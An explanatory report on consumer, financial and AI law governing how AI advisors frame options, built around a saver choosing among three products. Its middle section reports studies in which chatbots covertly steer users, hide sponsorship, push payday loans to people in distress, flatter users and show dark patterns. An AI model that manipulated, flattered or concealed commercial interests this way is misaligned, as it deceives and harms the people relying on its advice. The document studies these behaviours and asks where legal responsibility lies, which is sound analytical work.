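# Legal duties on how AI advisors present options and risks in the EU, the UK and the US

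## What does it mean for an AI advisor to frame a choice?

An AI advisor is any AI system that presents, ranks or recommends options to a person who then decides, whether or not it is licensed to advise. A bank's chat assistant is one, and so is a general-purpose chatbot while someone is asking it which savings account to open or which of two treatments to have. The advisor supplies the words, the order and the comparisons, and psychologists have known since the 1970s that these can change what people choose even when the facts stay the same. Law in the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States has long governed how salespeople, financial advisers and doctors present options. Much of that law predates language models, so applying it to them takes some interpretation.

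### A saver and three products

A saver asks an AI advisor where to put €10,000 for a year. The advisor has three products to present.

| Product | Terms | Balance after a year | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pays a guaranteed 4% | 10,400 | 400 (4%) |
| B | Gains 10% with probability 0.8, loses 10% with probability 0.2 | 11,000 or 9,000 | 600 (6%) |
| C | B with one percentage point more in fees | 10,900 or 8,900 | 500 (5%) |

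The expected gain is the average of the possible results, each weighted by its probability. For B, that is 0.8 × 10% − 0.2 × 10% = 6%. C charges its extra fee in good years and bad, so it gains 9% or loses 11%, and its expected gain is 0.8 × 9% − 0.2 × 11% = 5%.

B always leaves the saver 100 better off than C, so nobody has good reason to buy C. The choice between A and B depends on the saver. B earns 200 more on average, but in one year out of five it leaves the saver with 9,000, which is 1,400 less than A would have paid. Someone who needs the whole sum for a house deposit next spring has good reason to take A, while someone who can afford a bad year has good reason to take B.

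The company that operates the assistant earns commission on B. It can push savers towards B through how the assistant presents the products, without changing any figures in the table. The assistant can describe B as having "an 80% chance of a gain" without mentioning "a 1 in 5 chance of losing 1,000". It can also list C beside B, or write that "B will almost certainly beat cash".

Four terms cover these moves:

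- *Framing* is the choice of words, order and reference point for presenting the same facts. Example: "80% chance of a gain" against "1 in 5 chance of losing 1,000".
- *Choice architecture* is everything about how an advisor sets out the options, including their number, order, defaults and labels. Example: the assistant puts B at the top, labels it "popular" and opens the order form with B already ticked. Thaler, Sunstein and Balz (2012), in *Choice Architecture*, call whoever creates such an environment a choice architect.
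- A *decoy* is an option that is worse than one particular rival in every respect and so makes that rival look better. Example: C, next to B.
- *Certainty-weighted risk messaging* means stating a risk or benefit with a degree of confidence, in words or numbers, that affects how much weight the listener gives it. Example: "almost certainly", for a probability of 0.8.

### Gains and losses

The standard demonstration of framing is a question about an epidemic. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked 152 students to choose between two programmes for fighting a disease expected to kill 600 people. The first would save 200 people for certain. The second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of these students, 72% chose the certain programme. A second group of 155 read about the same programmes in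 terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain programme, although its outcome was the same in both descriptions.

They explain that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, and that wording can change that point. In their model the value of a gamble is w(p)v(x) + w(q)v(y), where x and y are the two possible outcomes, measured from the reference point, and p and q are their probabilities. The function v is how good or bad an outcome seems to a person, and w is the weight the person gives to its probability. Two features of v matter most. First, each further unit of gain or loss matters less than the one before, which makes people cautious about gains and willing to gamble over losses. Second, people feel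 a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size.

In a simplified version of the model, the saver counts losses double, counts gains at face value, and weighs probabilities correctly.

| Reference point | Value of A | Value of B | Saver prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 10,000 paid in | 400 | 0.8 × 1,000 − 2 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 400 | Neither |
| The 10,400 that A guarantees | 0 | 0.8 × 600 − 2 × 0.2 × 1,400 = −80 | A |
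| The 11,000 that B may reach | −2 × 600 = −1,200 | −2 × 0.2 × 2,000 = −800 | B |

An assistant can set the second reference point by saying "B could leave you 1,400 short of what A pays", and the third by saying "choosing A means giving up a likely 600". Both sentences are accurate. The reversal does not depend on the assumption that losses count twice as much as gains, because any saver for whom they count more than about 1.7 times as much will switch from A to B between the last two rows.

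Tversky and Kahneman retell an example from the economist Richard Thaler about a proposal to let shops charge credit-card users more. Representatives of the card companies asked that the price difference be called a "cash discount" rather than a "credit-card surcharge". The prices would be the same under either label, but shoppers give up a discount more readily than they pay a surcharge.

The saver's pair of sentences is a less pure example of framing than the epidemic, where both groups of students saw the full set of outcomes. "An 80% chance of a gain" leaves out the size of the possible loss, and "a 1 in 5 chance of losing 1,000" leaves out the gain. An assistant that used only one of these sentences would be both framing the choice and omitting information, and a lawyer may find the omission easier to challenge than the frame.

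Tversky and Kahneman called the effects they found large and systematic, "although by no means universal". Most respondents were students answering questionnaires in a classroom, but the reversal of preferences in the epidemic problem also appeared among university faculty and physicians.

### The pull of certainty

Kahneman and Tversky had already shown in *Prospect Theory* (1979) that people give extra weight to outcomes they regard as certain. They offered 95 respondents a choice between a sure 3,000 Israeli pounds, about a month's income for a typical family at the time, and an 80% chance of 4,000. The gamble was worth 3,200 on average, but 80% of respondents chose the sure 3,000. The next problem divided both probabilities by four, and 65% chose a 20% chance of 4,000 over a 25% chance of 3,000.

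Under expected utility theory, the usual account of rational choice under risk, anyone who prefers a sure 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000 should also prefer a 25% chance of 3,000 to a 20% chance of 4,000. Let u be the value a person places on a sum, with u(0) = 0. Taking the sure 3,000 implies that u(3,000) > 0.8 × u(4,000). Taking the 20% chance of 4,000 implies that 0.25 × u(3,000) < 0.20 × u(4,000). Multiplying both sides by four gives u(3,000) < 0.8 × u(4,000), which contradicts the first inequality. Kahneman and Tversky attributed switching between the two choices to what they called the certainty effect, in which people underweight probable outcomes compared with certain ones. The money was hypothetical, and they conceded that this raised questions about how far the results applied to real choices.

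B's chance of a gain is 0.8, the same as in the first gamble, so the word "guaranteed", which is true of A, makes A more attractive than its 4% return alone would. "Almost certainly" gives B some of the same appeal without justification, because B fails to beat A, or money left idle, in one year out of five. The 1979 respondents all saw exact odds, however, so their answers are direct evidence of how much people will give up for certainty, but only indirect evidence of how they respond to an advisor who exaggerates it.

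A description can also create a sense of certainty without containing anything false. Tversky and Kahneman report an unpublished study of a hypothetical vaccine that cut the risk of a disease from 20% to 10%. People found the vaccine more attractive when it was described as giving full protection against one of two equally likely strains of the virus than when it was described as working in half of all cases, although the reduction in risk was the same.

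### The option nobody picks

A decoy is an option added to a list to make another option, the target, more attractive. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, asked 153 business students to choose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, film and television sets, each described by two attributes. In one beer example, the target cost $1.80 a six-pack and had a quality rating of 50, while its competitor cost $2.60 and rated 70. The decoy cost $1.80 and rated 40. It was "asymmetrically dominated" because the target beat it outright, with higher quality at the same price, but the competitor did not, since it cost more.

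Adding a decoy raised the target's share by about 9 percentage points on average, although only 2% of choices in the repeated test went to the decoy. Most theories of choice at the time ruled this out, because under them a new option could take customers from the existing options but never add to them. One explanation Huber and colleagues considered is that the target is easy to compare with the decoy, while both are hard to compare with the competitor, so people who want to save effort choose the target because it wins the easy comparison.

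In the saver's case B is the target, A the competitor and C the decoy. C has the same chance of loss as B and a lower expected gain, though its 5% is still above A's 4%. Judging by the 1982 figures, C would probably be a fairly weak decoy. For lotteries, the category closest to an investment, the average shift was 2 points. The shift also depended on the decoy's position, at 13 points for decoys that were worse than the target on its weak attribute and 4 points, which was not statistically significant, for those that sat between the two rivals on the target's strong attribute. C is closer to the second kind because its expected gain is between A's and B's. An operator who had read the paper would have picked a different decoy, perhaps a fund with B's 6% expected gain and a higher chance of losing money.

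### Why no presentation is neutral

*Beyond nudges* (Johnson, Shu and colleagues, 2012) states that "there is no neutral architecture", so an assistant cannot avoid framing a choice by giving only the facts. Camilleri and Larrick (2015), in *Choice Architecture*, agree, but add that people's values and goals still shape what they choose. The assistant has to name one product first. Quoting expected gains favours B, and calling A "guaranteed" favours A. The saver may react differently to "losing 1,000" than to "losing 10%". Giving both the gain and the loss wording is fairer than giving one, but one of them still comes first. If the assistant declines to answer, the money stays where it is, which is also a default.

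Some presentations are better than others, because one frame can expose a mistake that another hides. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two choices together, one between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and the other between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. The most common combination, picked by 73%, was the sure gain with the risky loss. Together, these give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite combination gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better in either event. When 86 other people were shown the combined figures, all of them chose the better option. A table that sets B and C side by side helps the saver in the same way by making the extra fee plain.

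No table does that for A and B. The epidemic question has the same difficulty, because people who notice that they have contradicted themselves still cannot tell which of their two answers to give up. A legislator therefore cannot order advisors to use the unframed version, because there isn't one. The law has to distinguish acceptable from unacceptable framing in some other way, such as by whether a statement is false, whether the advisor left out something the person needed, whether the operator was steering for its own commission, or how far the wording was likely to move an ordinary listener. Jakubek (2026) argues in *The Legal Uncertainty of the Regulatory Regime Governing Online Choice Architecture*, a student thesis on EU consumer law, that companies cannot avoid influencing their customers and so need to know where the legal boundary lies. Jakubek concludes that EU law leaves it unclear,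 which harms both companies and consumers.

### Four bodies of law

Four bodies of law draw such lines, and a different activity triggers each.

Consumer protection law applies to businesses that sell to consumers. The main laws are the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 (UCPD), the UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 (DMCC Act) and Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. Financial advisers' duties apply to anyone who takes on an adviser's role. They include suitability, the duty to recommend only what fits the client's knowledge, finances, aims and tolerance of risk. Informed-consent law applies when patients are treated and requires that they be told of material risks, which are those that a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider significant. The bans on dark patterns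 (interface designs that deceive or manipulate users or impair their free choice) and on manipulative AI apply to those who design an interface or an AI system.

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act (the DFA proposal). According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), it would repeal the UCPD, re-enact its substance as a regulation that applies directly in every member state, and add nearly twenty new obligations on digital fairness. The European Parliament and the Council must agree before it becomes law, and as of December 2026 the UCPD remains in force.

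The operator of the saver's assistant could be subject to three of these bodies of law at once, because it sells to a consumer, may be acting as a financial adviser, and runs an AI system. Informed-consent law would apply only if the question were about medical treatment.

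## How much does AI framing change what people choose?

People choose a product much more often when a chatbot is instructed to promote it, and most of them do not notice the promotion. The evidence comes from a few randomised trials, nearly all with small stakes. Researchers know much less about slant that arises without such instructions, and there is little evidence so far that ordinary AI advice improves people's choices.

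### Advisors with a hidden goal

An early study, *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024), used a GPT-4 assistant that asked shoppers about their preferences and quietly steered them towards one product. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 233 people with GPT-4o. Some participants were given hypothetical purchases, such as finding a fitness tracker on a budget, and others were given emotional dilemmas, such as a quarrel with a close friend. Every scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. In the purchases, the harmful options were a product that probably did not exist, one that was over budget, and one with a low price but recurring fees. Participants rated the options before and after talking to an AI agent for at least ten turns.

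A neutral agent had instructions to help, while a manipulative agent had a hidden scoring system that gave it 100 points for steering the person to a particular harmful option, 50 for any other harmful option and none for the good one. In the financial scenarios, the paper's results section reports that participants switched to a harmful option in 61.4% of cases with the manipulative agent and 28.3% with the neutral one, a gap of 33 percentage points. The abstract gives 62.3% and 35.8%, a gap of about 27 points. In the emotional scenarios, the rates were 42.3% and 12.8%. A third agent, with the same hidden score and a list of psychological tactics, was no more effective than the plain manipulative one, so the goal was enough without the tactics. The study measured changes in ratings, and nobody spent any money.

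Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested a choice closer to a real purchase. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers in the US to pick one book to receive from a catalogue priced between about $3 and $10, and randomly marked one in five of the displayed books as sponsored. Readers used either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The detection score below is the share of the books a reader named as promoted that actually were promoted. Readers who noticed no promotion scored zero.

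| What the reader used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuading chatbot, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

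Listing sponsored books first had little effect. Instructing the models to persuade added 34 points with the same interface and the same models, so most of the effect came from what the chatbot wrote. Very little of what it wrote was made up. Adding caveats to the rival books and describing them in a few flat words were the two techniques most closely correlated with sponsored choices. This is only a correlation, because the models chose their own techniques during each conversation. An assistant promoting product B to the saver could do the same by warning that inflation may reduce the real value of A's 4%, and by giving A one dull sentence and B a warm paragraph, without saying anything false.

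Because sponsorship was random, the sponsored books were on average as good as the others. Readers in every group were also about equally likely to keep their book rather than swap it for a $1 bonus. The trial therefore measures how far a chatbot can shift people's choices, but provides little evidence of how much that shift harms them. Sabour and colleagues designed some options to be harmful, but the harm was hypothetical.

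*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, reports nine studies on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Gemini 3 Pro had a covert goal of arguing for one side, with or without instructions to use manipulative techniques. The comparison group read information cards that also favoured one side, so the conversation had to move people more than slanted written material did. The model did change beliefs and behaviour, but the results differed between subjects and between countries, so a figure for e-books cannot safely be applied to savings accounts. The number of manipulative cues in a conversation did not consistently predict success either, so a regulator could not tell how many people had changed their minds by counting cues in transcripts.

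An ordinary chatbot with nothing to sell may move people much less. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity. About a quarter of the 572 participants served as advisors, and the rest decided after talking to ChatGPT-5.5, a human advisor or nobody. Average donations were £25.80 with AI advice, £28.30 with human advice and £30.40 with none, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Yet participants rated the AI nearly a full standard deviation more trustworthy than the human advisors. The contrast with the e-books suggests that the sales goal matters more than the chat, although people may also have firmer views about giving to charity than about which novel to read.

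The stakes in these trials were small: a cheap book, an imaginary fitness tracker, a chance of £97. A saver with €10,000 might read more carefully, or might rely more on an advisor because the subject is difficult. None of the trials isolated the effect of gain and loss wording or tested a decoy. The persuasion they tested also differs from the advertising that large AI companies document. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reviewed official documentation for the main assistants and found mostly separate, labelled ads, such as those below a ChatGPT response.

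### Where the slant comes from

A slanted answer can come from an operator's instruction, a tendency the model learned in training, or the way the user phrased the question.

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models as flight-booking assistants. The system prompt, which contains the operator's instructions and is given to the model before the conversation begins, encouraged but did not require them to favour certain airlines. The models chose between a sponsored flight and a comparable one at about half the price, and 18 of the 23 recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. When a user asked to book the cheaper airline and a model brought up the sponsored one anyway, it failed to disclose the sponsorship in about 65% of cases on average. The researchers found no false statements about either flight.

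That study had no human participants, and its models date from 2025 or earlier. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated it in *Just Ask for a Table* with ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI models. Qwen3.5-9B, released in February 2026, had the highest rate of sponsored recommendations, at 81%. When a user in financial distress asked for advice and the system prompt named payday lenders as sponsors, the open-weight models promoted payday loans in 958 of 1,000 trials. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never did so in the original study, which suggests that a model need not follow such an instruction.

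Instructions can also influence choices through the questions an assistant asks. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) describes a simulation in which one system asked a shopper about a single preference and a separate system, which did not know who the sponsor was, made the recommendation. When the first system was told to ask about the sponsor's advantage and leave out its rival's, sponsored choices rose by 30 percentage points. A milder commercial instruction did not have this effect. The saver's assistant could similarly ask "How important is growth to you?" and never ask whether the saver could afford a loss.

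It is harder to hold anyone responsible for a model's habitual behaviour. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models with 660 prompts written to draw out six kinds of dark pattern. Other language models judged the replies. Newer models have since overtaken all 14.

| Pattern | What the model does | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Changes the meaning of a text while summarising or rephrasing it | 79% |
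| User retention | Fosters a false sense of friendship | 77% |
| Harmful generation | Produces harmful content | 55% |
| Anthropomorphization | Presents itself as a person | 35% |
| Brand bias | Favours its developer's products | 29% |
| Sycophancy | Shades the truth to agree with the user | 13% |

The prompts were adversarial, so these rates do not describe everyday use, and they are now mainly of historical interest. The differences between models are more informative. Brand bias ranged from 1% in Mistral 7B to 64% in GPT-4, and models from the same company tended to score alike. This suggests that choices made in development contributed to the behaviour, even if nobody intended it.

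The Center for Democracy & Technology, a US non-profit, reached a similar view in May 2026. Its report, *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026), draws 37 patterns from earlier research and sorts them into five areas: exploiting data and memory, misleading information, engagement at the expense of autonomy, false emotional connection, and pressure to spend. Selective framing and sycophancy fall under misleading information. The report gives no rates for these patterns and describes their effects on users as hypothetical. It argues that a dark pattern can emerge from a model's behaviour without any designer intending it, though developers can also tune a model to steer people towards particular products.

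Sycophancy is the tendency most likely to bias advice. In the lottery study, 87% of the AI advisors affirmed the person's plan, compared with 47% of the human advisors. Participants rated advisors who agreed with them as less manipulative.

The user's wording also affects what the AI recommends. The flight assistants recommended the expensive ticket 64% of the time to people whose messages suggested a well-paid job and 49% of the time to people who seemed poorer. In the lottery study, when the researchers put the donation question to the model directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, when it suggested a sum at all, it suggested £36.70 on average, almost exactly what the human advisors did. Users can also word their requests to get less biased advice. When Maier, Sopa and colleagues had the simulated traveller ask for a neutral comparison table first,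 sponsored recommendations by the open-weight models fell from 46.9% to 1.0%.

The source of an assistant's wording matters wherever a law depends on purpose. Suppose the assistant writes that B "will almost certainly beat cash". If the system prompt contains an instruction to promote B, that is evidence of what the operator wanted. If the phrase comes from a trained habit of sounding agreeable, nobody chose it, and a rule that requires an intention to manipulate may not cover it, even though the saver reads the same words. An operator that notices the habit and keeps it because commissions are up is between these two cases. If the saver wrote "I'm sick of earning 4%, talk me into B", it is hard to blame the operator for the reply's enthusiasm.

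In practice, these causes combine. Given the same mild instruction, Grok 4.1 Fast made sponsored recommendations 83% of the time and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%, so the instruction's effect depended on the model's training. GPT-5.1's rate was often above 90% even when Wu and colleagues told it to consider only the customer's interests. An operator could write that prompt in good faith and still mislead its customers. Researchers disagree about how much intention should matter. Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as deliberate, while Joshi and colleagues count a pattern as dark whether or not anyone intended it, and note that legal definitions are narrower than theirs. A rule based on effects avoids this disagreement, but it holds operators responsible for slant they may not have known about.

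### Labels and warnings

Labels have done little so far. In the e-book trial, 55.5% of readers chose a sponsored book when they saw an upfront warning and "Sponsored" labels, compared with 61.2% without them. The difference was not statistically significant, but a modest benefit is possible because the sampling error leaves room for a true drop of up to about 12 points. The readers who saw labels also took part about two weeks after those who did not.

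A disclosure's content seems to affect how far a chatbot shifts people's attitudes. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 UK adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a government policy. Without a disclosure, attitudes moved 12.6 points towards the chatbot's position on a 100-point scale. They moved 13.1 points with a prominent notice, modelled on the EU AI Act's transparency rule, that the content was AI-generated. The shift fell to 6.3 points when the notice also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including one to hide its aim.

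The plain notice probably failed because at least 98% of participants in every group already knew they were talking to an AI. Knowing this may hinder persuasion less than it once did, since *Selling in the Wild* (2026) cites research from 2019 in which early disclosure of an AI seller reduced purchases. For the saver, the equivalent of the fuller notice would be "This assistant has instructions to recommend B, and we earn commission on it." It is unclear whether that would halve sales of B, because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured opinions about policy, and the warning to e-book readers, which also disclosed that the chatbot would promote certain products, had much less effect.

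Another possibility is to warn people during the conversation. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) built a separate program that monitors a chat and alerts the user when it detects a dark pattern. They tested it on 150 people who were planning a trip and researching a presentation with a chatbot that used scripted manipulation. Immediate warnings cut the rate at which people followed the slanted recommendations from 71.7% to 53.7%. Neither briefing people beforehand nor making them write a response to each warning significantly reduced the rate. Each of the five groups had only about 30 people. Participants hardly ever flagged manipulation themselves, so a law that relies on consumer complaints would miss most of it. Sycophancy was among the least noticed patterns, at 4%, and the most often obeyed, at 77%.

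### Whether AI advice helps

Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a national trial by Luettgau and colleagues (2025) with 6,474 participants, in which up to 79% followed a chatbot's suggestions on health, careers or relationships after one twenty-minute conversation. The trial found no improvement in their well-being. The e-book readers enjoyed the chatbot more than the search page, but were no more confident that their book would suit them.

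The best evidence of a benefit comes from the neutral agent in Sabour and colleagues' experiment. In the emotional scenarios, participants switched to the best option in 28.2% of cases and to a harmful one in 12.8%. In the financial scenarios, the figures were much closer, at 31.7% and 28.3%. The abstract instead gives 35.8% for harmful switches, in which case they would outnumber the good ones. Every participant talked to an agent, so the experiment can't show how many would have changed their minds alone.

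## Who is legally responsible for how an AI presents options?

A business that gives its customers an AI advisor is usually responsible for what the advisor writes, whether any slant came from an instruction, from training or from another firm's model. The AI itself cannot be responsible, because it is not a legal person in the EU, the UK or the US. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, applied the same idea to the federal hacking law. According to the technology site Techdirt, the court held that a person, not the AI agent, does the "accessing", which leaves the harder question of which person that is.

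If a bank runs the saver's assistant, it is easy to say who is legally responsible for how it presents options. It is harder if the company running it sells none of the three products. US companies also have two defences that European companies mostly lack: freedom of speech and immunity for hosting other people's content.

### Three kinds of operator

EU and UK consumer law applies when a trader engages in a commercial practice that affects consumers. A trader is anyone acting for business purposes, or on behalf of someone who is. Under the UCPD, a commercial practice is anything a trader does, omits or communicates that is directly connected with promoting, selling or supplying a product to consumers. The DMCC Act covers acts and omissions "relating to" the promotion or supply of the trader's own product or another trader's. The next test under both laws is the practice's effect on a consumer's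 transactional decision, meaning a decision whether, how and on what terms to buy, pay for, keep or use a product. Section 5 has a lower threshold because it covers practices "in or affecting commerce".

| Who runs the saver's assistant | Trader? | Commercial practice? | Transactional decision? | Commerce under Section 5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bank that sells B | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A general assistant that earns commission on B | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
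| A general assistant that carries advertising | Yes | Probably, if the advertiser influences the answer | Yes | Yes |
| A general assistant with no stake in B | Yes, because it sells its own service | Unclear | Yes | Yes |

These rules apply even if a bank gives a misleading answer to only one saver. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a complaint about UPC, a Hungarian cable company that had given one subscriber the wrong date for the end of a billing period. The court held that a single wrong answer to one customer was a commercial practice. It did not matter that the mistake was unintentional or that the customer could have found the right date elsewhere. The explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the UCPD already applies to traders outside the EU who target consumers inside it. In the US, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC)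 has no authority over banks, but banking regulators enforce the same prohibition against them.

A company that earns commission on a product its AI assistant presents is promoting another trader's product, which the DMCC Act expressly covers. The European Commission's 2021 guidance on the UCPD likewise treats platforms that earn their revenue from commission or targeted advertising as traders. The result is the same under US law. In 2020 the FTC settled a case against LendEDU, a loan-comparison website that had advertised objective rankings while selling places in them.

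It is less clear how the UCPD applies to assistants funded by advertising. In 2013 the Court of Justice held in *RLvS* that the UCPD could not be used against a free newspaper that had printed sponsored articles without the label German law required, because the articles promoted the sponsors' products and not the newspaper. A company that funds its assistant through advertising could try the same argument. The argument would be weak if a sponsor had paid to influence the answer, since the assistant would then be recommending a product on the sponsor's behalf to someone about to choose. It would be stronger if the advertisement appeared in a labelled box below the answer and the advertiser had no part in the answer. Most advertising on the large assistants is of this separate kind, so the answer itself resembles one from an assistant with no stake in the user's choice.

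Suppose the saver pays a subscription for a general chatbot whose developer earns nothing from A, B or C. The developer is a trader because it sells subscriptions, but whether its answer about B is a commercial practice depends on which product is relevant. If the relevant product is B, the newspaper ruling suggests that the UCPD does not apply, because the answer does not promote B on anyone's behalf. If it is the chatbot, a misleading answer could be a commercial practice, because the answer is what the subscriber pays for and so is part of how the developer supplies the chatbot. This wider reading is plausible, but a court might hesitate to adopt it because it would make every wrong answer about a purchase a possible breach of consumer law.

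The DFA proposal might make the question less important. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) lists AI agents that act on people's behalf among the problems the proposal addresses. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, Article 10 would prohibit deceptive or manipulative online interfaces for all traders, regardless of business model. A subscription chatbot has an interface, but whether the text of its answers is part of that interface is a separate question.

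Section 5 can apply to a company even if it does not sell the product its assistant recommends. The FTC may still find it easier to challenge a company's claims about its assistant than to challenge the assistant's answers. Its 2025 order against DoNotPay, for example, concerned the company's advertising of an "AI lawyer".

Other laws may apply where consumer law does not. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports that a man is suing OpenAI in a California state court, alleging that inaccurate medical advice from ChatGPT led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. His claim does not depend on OpenAI having sold him a treatment.

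A German court has also held a company responsible for AI text where no sale was involved. Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) describes a temporary injunction from the Regional Court of Munich over AI-written summaries at the top of Google's search results, which had falsely linked two publishers to scams. The court treated the summaries as Google's own statements because they drew connections that appeared in none of the linked sources. The case protected the businesses described in the summaries, not the consumers who read them. Google has announced an appeal. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules* that the ruling, if it holds, could apply to every AI answer engine.

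### Answering for a chatbot as for an employee

The clearest official statement on who is responsible comes from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law. In *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, guidance published on 9 March 2026, the CMA tells businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent "in the same way you are responsible for what an employee does", even if another firm designed or supplies the agent.

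In its guidance, the CMA advises businesses to train their agents to comply with consumer law, test them before release, have people check their work regularly, and fix problems quickly, especially when an agent deals with many customers or vulnerable ones. Customers should know they are dealing with an AI if that might affect their decisions. These precautions make a breach less likely, but the CMA does not present them as an excuse for one, and it repeats that the business is ultimately responsible if its agent does something illegal.

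In one CMA example close to the saver's case, a deal-comparison service uses an AI agent to ask customers what they want and recommend the cheapest match. The CMA expects the service to disclose how much of the market it searched, how it ranks results and any links with suppliers. On that basis, the operator of the saver's assistant should disclose its commission on B and explain why B comes first. The example does not cover gain and loss wording or decoys. However, the law firm Ashurst reports that the CMA considers it likely unlawful for an agent to steer, pressure or mislead consumers in a way that harms their economic interests. "Steer" could cover more than false statements.

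The guidance is the CMA's interpretation of the DMCC Act, and a court could disagree with it. But the CMA can act on it using its new direct enforcement powers. HSF Kramer's *CMA focus on agentic AI and impact on consumers* (2026) explains that these powers apply to AI agents' conduct just as they do to human conduct.

Air Canada contested this view in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small Canadian case decided by the Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt used the airline's website chatbot in November 2022, on the day Moffatt's grandmother died. The chatbot wrote that people who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page stating that the airline did not accept such requests after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for about C$1,640 and applied within the 90 days. The airline refused, although one of its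 representatives admitted by email that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". Rivers held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. The claim was negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, an inaccurate or misleading statement made carelessly, reasonable reliance on it and a resulting loss. Rivers found all of these and awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

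The decision has little weight as precedent. It comes from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, and Business Law Today acknowledges that it "is not a court decision". Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline. Hedley (2024), in a message to a mailing list for legal academics titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially. The case supports treating a chatbot's words as the company's own. But the chatbot's statement was plainly wrong, so the case does not help decide whether accurate words can be unlawful because they steer the customer.

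### The developer's share

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider is the company that develops an AI system and places it on the market, and the deployer is the company that uses it in its own business. Few banks train their own models, but a bank that builds an assistant on another firm's model and launches it under its own name can be both provider and deployer.

Consumer law does not use these categories. The bank is responsible for the assistant because it is the trader the saver deals with. The law firm Reed Smith (2026) likewise concludes from recent UK and EU guidance that a business remains accountable for how it uses an AI system bought from someone else.

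Even a careful prompt can leave an assistant slanted, as the flight-booking tests showed, so holding the bank responsible can seem harsh. But unlike the saver, the bank can test the model before using it, choose another one, and negotiate a contract under which the developer covers its losses.

Developers also have some direct legal exposure. The AI Act's prohibitions on harmful manipulation apply to providers as well as deployers, and Reed Smith notes that they may be relevant to the design of agents. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. But it compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would not help a saver who lost 1,000 on B.

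Responsibility is less clearly divided once an assistant can buy B as well as recommend it. In *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, the law professor Christoph Busch finds that existing EU rules say little about how the consumer, agent provider and trader should share the risk when an agent buys the wrong product. Busch also warns that merchants who run agents have an inherent incentive to make them favour the merchants' own products, in ways consumers may not be able to see.

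### What a disclaimer can do

Many chatbots carry a notice that AI can make mistakes, and many companies' terms of use tell customers not to rely on the answers. Neither removes the company's duties under consumer law. A regulator is not a party to the contract between the company and the customer, so the contract cannot stop it from enforcing the UCPD or the DMCC Act. Under the EU's Unfair Contract Terms Directive and the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015, an unfair term does not bind the consumer. In the US, small print does not make a misleading overall impression lawful under Section 5 of the FTC Act.

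Courts have also rejected the argument that the customer should have checked the information, as in the UPC ruling and *Moffatt*. The Munich court rejected it too, when Google argued that users could verify its summaries themselves.

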